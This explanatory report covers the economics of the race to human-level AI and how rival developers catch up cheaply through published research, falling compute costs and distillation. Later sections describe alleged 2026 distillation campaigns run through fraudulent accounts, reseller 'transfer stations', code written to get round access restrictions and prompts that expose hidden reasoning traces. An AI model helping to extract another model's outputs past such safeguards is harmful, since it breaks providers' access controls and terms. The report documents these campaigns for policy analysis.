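# The race to human-level AI and how rivals can acquire it cheaply

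## The race to human-level AI and what it costs to lead or follow

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are spending heavily to build increasingly capable AI, and some say AGI is their goal. Governments follow the work closely because it could strengthen their economies and armed forces.

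The company that reaches a new capability first also pays for the failed experiments and unreleased models along the way. A company that comes later already knows that the capability is possible, and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, an institute that gathers data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs for its released models. Denain and Wu infer that a rival might match the leader for a fraction of the price if it could learn the results of the other nine tenths without paying for them, but they find only weak evidence that followers save money this way. The size of the saving matters to anyone considering funding a leader, because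 their money may also help its rivals.

### What counts as human-level

There is no agreed definition of human-level AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale on which a "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy is rated separately. A system that answers as well as a typical professional in most fields, but needs a person to direct it, could therefore meet DeepMind's definition and fail OpenAI's. Two governments using different definitions could disagree about whether a rival had reached human-level AI.

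Security analysts tend to ask about a particular capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, worried that such a system could give whoever got it first a sudden military advantage, and that the race itself could bring on a conflict rather than deter one. His example is easier to test than a general definition of AGI, and a rival might copy the capability it describes without having AGI in any full sense.

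### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Before training starts, researchers choose a design, collect data and run smaller experiments to see which ideas still work as models get larger.

Pre-training comes next and sets most of the weights. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right fragment more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of fragments. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

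Post-training turns a pretrained model into something useful. In one part, developers collect examples of good answers, from people or from another model, and train the model to reproduce them. In the other part, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Models learn to reason through long problems in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning.

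Inference is running the finished model to perform tasks. It requires the weights and enough chips to hold them and do the arithmetic, and the cost rises with every user.

A follower can enter this process at several points. Before pre-training, published methods reduce the number of experiments it needs to run. In post-training, it can train its model to imitate a rival model's answers, which the industry calls distillation. If it has a model's weights, it can go straight to inference and needs training only to change the model.

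### Who is competing

As of December 2026, private American companies lead the race. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. The Chinese field is much more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot AI and MiniMax also have model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, has one, and it trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. These companies are generally some months behind the American leaders, though the order changes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly after its release in July 2026 (Associated Press, *China closes AI technology gap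 with the U.S*, 2026).

Countries may not all be racing towards the same goal. Gul contrasts American attempts at AGI with a Chinese interest in practical applications and in spreading AI through the economy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows that this may be so, but points to signs of a turn towards AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan. How well a follower's strategy can work depends partly on the country's goal. Getting each capability some months late may matter little to a country that mainly wants AI in its factories and offices, provided that it gets the capability cheaply, but the same delay would matter much more to a country that expects the first AGI to settle the balance of power.

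Governments take part as customers, funders and regulators. Mitre urged the US government to find military uses for the technology and to let the people who would operate it experiment with it. Governments also fund the field through state universities such as Tsinghua. The most important regulations for the race are the US-led export controls, which keep many advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China.

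Governments mostly do not build the frontier models. Mitre named this as one of the difficulties for Washington, and it is the sharpest contrast with the atomic bomb and the race to the Moon. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and NASA ran Apollo, and the Soviet programmes also belonged to the state. Those governments set the goal, paid for the work and could classify the results. In AI, the money comes largely from investors and customers. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Epoch AI judges the American data-centre build-out to be larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo were at their peaks, and by May 2026 it put the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

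Private ownership also makes the technology harder to keep from rivals. Unlike the Manhattan Project, an AI company has to sell access to its models to pay for them, and its customers may include rivals. Its researchers can also leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

### What the leader pays for

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

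Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September 2026. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it spent nearly $10 billion on these in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, by the time a follower has spent a year matching a leader's model, the leader's computing budget has tripled or quadrupled.

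These totals overstate the cost of discovery because they include the cost of serving customers. No company publishes a full breakdown by stage, but estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 together give a rough one.

| Part of the bill | What a leader paid | Can a follower skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models | About $4.5 billion, OpenAI, 2024 (Denain and Wu) | Much of it in theory; less in practice so far |
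| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion, OpenAI, 2024 (Denain and Wu) | Only by obtaining the weights |
| Data bought or made by hand | No separate figure | Partly, by training on a rival's outputs |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion, Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | Partly; it still needs engineers, but may pay them less |
| Chips for inference | $2.7 billion, Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | No, though a smaller model or fewer users cost less |

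Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development computing. These figures are approximate because they are based on press reports of the company's own projections.

When people talk about the cost of training a model, they usually mean the final run, whose price is fairly easy to estimate. Denain and Wu divide the number of arithmetic operations in the run by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rent. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, working at a quarter of that speed, performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour. The run would therefore need about 4.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million at $2 each. With the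 ranges that Denain and Wu allow for rent and pre-training efficiency, the estimate could fall between about $5 million and $22 million. These figures exclude earlier experiments, so the price of a final run is a poor guide to what a company spent to be able to do it.

### How much a follower really saves

If followers can skip the exploration, the final training run should take up a larger share of their research computing than of a leader's. Denain and Wu could check this because MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared the disclosed spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later.

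MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, with 22.6% going to final runs. That is more than twice OpenAI's 9.6%, as the theory predicts. Z.ai spent $216 million and put 12.3% into final runs, which is close to OpenAI's share. The MiniMax result is also shaky, because much of it comes from a very uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on video. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is to be expected with only three companies.

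The test also does not directly measure how large a budget a follower needs, only how the follower divides it. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's did over the year measured, and about 23 times as much as Z.ai's. Some of that difference may reflect borrowed knowledge, and some must reflect the followers' smaller and less capable models, but the figures do not separate the two.

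Epoch AI doubts that copying can close the gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and both Chinese companies still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower that understood a leader's method on the day of release would have to do its own training run. Epoch AI supposes this would take three months, during which the leader would keep improving. The argument seems right for a rival that wants to overtake the leader, but weaker for one that would be content with last year's best model at a low price.

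A follower does save on staff, but the saving has little to do with copying. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower that pays less may also lose some of its best people, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Followers' spending differs most from leaders' in the share that goes to inference. Epoch AI's figures put that share at about 28% for Anthropic in 2025, compared with 12% for MiniMax in the first nine months of that year and 3% for Z.ai in the first half. The most likely reason is that MiniMax and Z.ai had few paying customers. Their revenues for their respective periods were $53 million and $27 million. A state that copied a frontier model and then wanted millions of people, or a whole military, to use it would still have to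 pay the full cost of inference.

Cheap copying would also affect how much leaders invest. Epoch AI cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that firms invest too little in research when others can use the results without paying. If followers could avoid most of the cost of frontier development, investors would have less reason to keep funding it, and followers would eventually have less to copy. The amounts invested in 2026 suggest that investors do not yet expect this, or that they think a short lead is profitable enough anyway.

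### Four routes to a leader's capability

A follower that wants to avoid these costs has four main routes, and can combine them.

| Route | What passes along it | Does the leader consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Published work | Methods, results, and the knowledge that something is possible | Yes, to what it chooses to publish |
| Distillation | A model's answers, which a rival uses as training examples | Usually not, if the aim is a competing model |
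| Open weights | The trained model itself, ready to run or modify | Yes, by releasing the file |
| Theft | Weights, code or unpublished research | No |

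## How published research and falling costs help rivals

Using published work is the oldest of these routes and breaks no rules. Published work also contributes to the yearly fall in the price of any given AI capability, so a rival that waits will pay less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

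### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues split the falling price into two parts, hardware and algorithms. A developer who spends i dollars on computing gets f_h(i) arithmetic operations at current hardware prices. The developer's algorithms then turn those operations into a model with performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, so the same money buys more operations and the same number of operations produces a better model.

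The computing performance a dollar buys has risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the gain at about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. But a follower that rents its chips may not see that saving in any given year, because rents depend on demand. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost $3.28 an hour in September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Buyers who could not get newer chips were turning to older ones, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

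By most estimates, algorithms have improved much faster than chips. "Algorithms" here includes new model designs, better training methods and better data.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help both followers and leaders. Followers benefit from what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Leaders benefit from what they call the performance effect, in which a given sum buys more performance each year, so a developer already at the frontier can go beyond it.

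In one illustration, a large company, a smaller company and an individual all cannot yet afford to train a model with some "Capability X". An efficiency gain first brings it within the large company's budget. After another gain the smaller company can afford it too, but by then the large company has moved on to something better. Eventually the individual gets Capability X as well, but the large company stays ahead of the smaller one, and the smaller one stays ahead of the individual.

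This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of each improvement at once, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leaders keep raising their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Leaders also keep some improvements secret. Both practices widen the gap, but followers can narrow it by using models that others trained.

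The leader's advantage also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending on that task now brings almost no improvement. A government that wants AI for a task with a similar ceiling can wait, but such a ceiling is much harder to identify for scientific research or cyberattacks.

### How long a rival has to wait

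A short formula turns the access effect into a waiting time:

cost(n) = C / gⁿ

If the leader paid C for a capability and its cost falls by a factor of g each year, the same capability costs C/gⁿ after n years. Suppose the leader paid $100 million and g is 3. The cost is then about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. A rival with $10 million can afford it once 3ⁿ reaches 10, which takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

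The answer depends heavily on g, and most recent estimates are higher than 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They then subtracted compute's contribution from the progress of frontier models and attributed the rest to better algorithms and data. On their scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, and better methods add 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

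The uncertainty is very large. The first number comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and other work and estimates about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is probably the best current value for the formula, because it includes the training that turns a pretrained model into a reasoning model, which older estimates mostly miss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach an existing capability, which is even closer to a follower's position. That amount fell by a median factor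 of 16 a year across capability levels and a weighted average of 60, though the author expects about 20 for the following year.

| Estimate of g | Central value and range | Wait for a rival with a tenth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

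These waits leave out the effect of cheaper chips. If chip rents fell as fast as chip performance per dollar has risen, the wait under Epoch AI's central estimate would be ten months instead of twelve.

Some other figures are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's method, which draws a line through the most efficient models at each level, can produce large errors because each line is based on a handful of models. Epoch AI found cases where this kind of calculation gave a gain of 30,000 times a year.

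Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. A rival that reaches the same capability a year later therefore spends less on running its model as well as on training it.

### What followers can read, and what they cannot

The most valuable algorithms so far have been published in papers anyone could read. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT, attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Most of the rest came from a 2022 paper in which DeepMind showed that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used.

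The same study gives a reason to doubt that a small rival gets the full value of g. In its experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this is a very long extrapolation from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations. If gains grow with scale, the developers who spend the most get the most from a published idea.

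Better data may account for much of the remaining progress, and it is harder to copy from a paper than a design is. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by differences in design, and suspects that carefully filtered and artificially generated training data account for much of it. A rival that reads about the value of good data must still buy it, make it or extract it from somebody else's model.

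Leading AI developers have also become much more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

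Pilz and colleagues think that improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. These employees can pass on unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed, and failed experiments made up most of what the leader paid for. Researchers can legally take their general skills to a new employer, but not their old employer's code or confidential documents. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but notes that people also move to richer companies, especially from universities.

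### Knowing that it can be done

Even a secretive leading laboratory shows its rivals that a goal is reachable when it announces a result. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals put more effort into a goal once they know that someone has reached it.

Its first example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

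In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delays were longer than the gaps between release dates.

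DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times its estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to add reasoning.

If both estimates are right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute attributed to o1. Nearly all of o1's compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek's model. Counting from then, the improvement was about thirtyfold a year, which is fast but within Epoch AI's range, and DeepSeek may have had help from other models' outputs. Counting from o1 instead gives four months and a thousandfold improvement a year, far above any serious estimate of g.

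OpenAI has since given its rivals another such signal by publishing figures on how well its pretrained models predict text they have not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from these figures that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Rivals now have good reason to look for OpenAI's methods, even though they cannot learn them from the figures.

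### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous figure for the cost of following a leader is for DeepSeek-V3, the base model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $5.58 million. The $9 million estimated earlier for R1 is higher partly because it includes the reasoning training and is based on lower chip efficiency.

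The figure is a reasonable price for what it covers. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The $2 rent is assumed, and does not show what it would cost a new competitor to assemble thousands of chips and keep them running. The total also excludes salaries, data collection, and anything DeepSeek gained from the outputs of models that other companies had paid to train.

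Many readers took $5.6 million, the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, as the price of catching up with OpenAI, and technology shares fell sharply after R1 came out. They were comparing one training run with an American company's whole budget. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at MiniMax (23%) or Z.ai (12%), the total computing cost behind V3 was roughly $25 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the real share, but it suggests that the popular figure was several times too low even for computing alone, without engineers' pay.

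V3's cost also looks less surprising when its final training run is compared with GPT-4's. GPT-4's reportedly cost up to $100 million. V3 came out 21 months later, and its final run cost $5.6 million. That is a fall of about fivefold a year, in line with the general trend. DeepSeek's engineers did very good work, but much of the saving came from training the model later.

### Whether borrowed ideas can close a tenfold gap

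Borrowed ideas help a follower catch up only if it gains more from them than the leader does. Epoch AI argues that it often doesn't, because the leader can borrow them too. If both adopt the same improvement, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has that tenfold disadvantage.

Chinese companies have produced ideas worth borrowing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers, and that copying from American models does not fully explain China's progress. A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation and memory a model needs to process a long text, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot has tackled the same problem with another design, which can handle up to a million word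 fragments at once.

The best-known DeepSeek technique used abroad is a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. This saves memory and compute because no second model is needed to estimate how well each attempt should have done. Nvidia used GRPO to train its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on it for Olmo 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they have taken from Chinese work. But they can read DeepSeek's papers and DeepSeek cannot read their internal ones, so publication may now help the leaders more than the followers.

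Epoch AI also cites economic research which found that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technologies raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of that size could make up for having a tenth of the compute. But market value is a poor measure of AI capability, so this is weak evidence either way.

On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to about 0.39 points, and frontier models have been gaining 0.55 points a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute and all of the leader's methods would therefore trail by about eight months, or six to ten months across the three Llama generations. If it learned each new method six months late, it would fall about three months further behind. If its compute also stayed flat while the leader's kept growing, it would lose about another five months every year.

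Epoch AI therefore seems right that shared ideas do not close the gap. But a tenfold difference in compute sounds much larger than the eight-month delay it amounts to. To stay even that close, the follower has to keep increasing its compute as fast as the leader does.

Some researchers expect the gap to matter less in future. A policy brief from MIT (2026) argues that each extra dollar spent on training brings a smaller improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. The diminishing returns fit the data from Ho and colleagues, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. But this pattern also means a company with ten times the compute stays about the same number of points ahead. Meek models therefore catch up only on tasks where the extra points no longer make a useful difference.

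All these calculations use rates of progress from before 2026. If OpenAI's recent acceleration comes from methods it has kept private, followers have not yet benefited from it, and the delay could be longer than eight months.

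## Training on a rival's model outputs

A leading company can keep its training methods secret, but it has to show customers its models' answers. A follower can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them. This is called distillation. The leader's model is the teacher and the follower's is the student. The follower gets examples of what the teacher can do, but not the leader's weights, code or data.

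Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The U.S. and Chinese governments are quarrelling over unauthorised distillation, in which a developer breaks the teacher model's terms of use or gets round its access limits, usually to build a competing model.

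### How a student model learns from a teacher

The follower first writes or gathers prompts in areas where its model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It can then discard bad answers, for example code that does not run. Finally, it trains the student to predict each saved answer one word fragment (or "token") at a time, much as pre-training teaches a model to predict text from the internet.

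For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the imitation loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher produced, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. Lowering the loss therefore makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher did.

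Classical distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, needs more than the teacher's text. It uses the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. At each position, the loss is:

L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance, "therefore" 30% and "but" 10%, the student learns about all three words from the full list, but the saved text contains only the one that came up. A follower without the list can ask the same question many times, because the average imitation loss over many answers approaches the classical loss, but it pays for every repetition. Companies that sell access to frontier models generally don't share the full probabilities, so unauthorised distillation relies on text.

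A student model can learn a lot from very little text. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, trained a base model on fewer than 920 distilled examples. The resulting model reasoned notably better than before, and better than versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. It tried several approaches to a problem and checked its own progress more often. The most likely explanation for this improvement from so few examples is that the base model already had much of the necessary knowledge and the examples taught it how to use that knowledge.

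### Four uses for a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four things a follower can get from a stronger model. The most familiar is new training material, known as synthetic data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found this paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The review also found that Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

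Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, are more valuable than answers alone because they also show the student how to reach the answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while a student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, but followers keep finding prompts that reveal them.

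A teacher can also clean data that the follower already has, by picking out duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning.

The last use is grading the student's attempts in reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works after being translated into another programming language. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The student trains on its own attempts and takes only the grades from the teacher, so it isn't imitating the teacher.

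### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025, but the most detailed allegations came a year later. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to get round its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming the company behind it.

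The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. He promised that the administration would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those entities accountable.

Anthropic made its largest allegation in June, when it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). By September Anthropic had counted campaigns by seven China-based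 laboratories since its February disclosure (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). ThePrint, an Indian news site, listed Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among them.

Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

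Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, treats them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The numbers may also be too low, since Anthropic can count only the activity it detects.

### How Chinese developers get access

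Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese users rely on a grey market of resellers. Intermediaries known as transfer stations pass requests to American models and hide the requests' origin. Uren reports prices as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. Customers include academics, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so traffic from a transfer station does not by itself show that anyone is distilling.

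A developer may not need to send its own prompts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations without asking and sell them as training data. According to Anthropic, some laboratories have also passed their own users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and kept the exchanges. Large cloud companies are another weak point, because they sell access to the same models and may promise customers not to show their conversations to the model's developer.

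### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials have defended distillation in general, telling American officials at talks in Chengdu in July that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its researchers' use of OpenAI models. It has denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

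Reuters found no document in which the Chinese government told companies to distil American models. Beijing does encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, and eight agencies included it in a manufacturing policy in January 2026. This is consistent with Beijing knowing about the campaigns but does not show that it directed them.

The fullest academic rebuttal from China is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which accuses Washington of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on outputs from OpenAI's models, and few people called that theft. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

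The point about the books is hard to answer, because American companies trained their models on other people's work without permission and now object when others train on theirs. Alpaca and Vicuna are weaker comparisons. Toner notes that the field generally accepts distillation by academics who are not building a commercial rival, and neither project is accused of using thousands of fake accounts. The Fudan article also cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Cursor did not need to distil anything because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use.

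### What the data would cost

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The table applies this rate to each company, though the average probably varied between campaigns.

The cost estimate uses DeepSeek's price for its V4-Pro model, which is $3.48 per million output tokens, according to Fudan University. American frontier models cost considerably more, so the estimate is too low for a buyer paying Anthropic's official prices.

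| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | Estimated tokens | Cost at $3.48 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 270–720 billion | $0.9–2.5 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 120–325 billion | $0.4–1.1 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use | 32–85 billion | $0.1–0.3 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1.4–3.8 billion | $5,000–13,000 |

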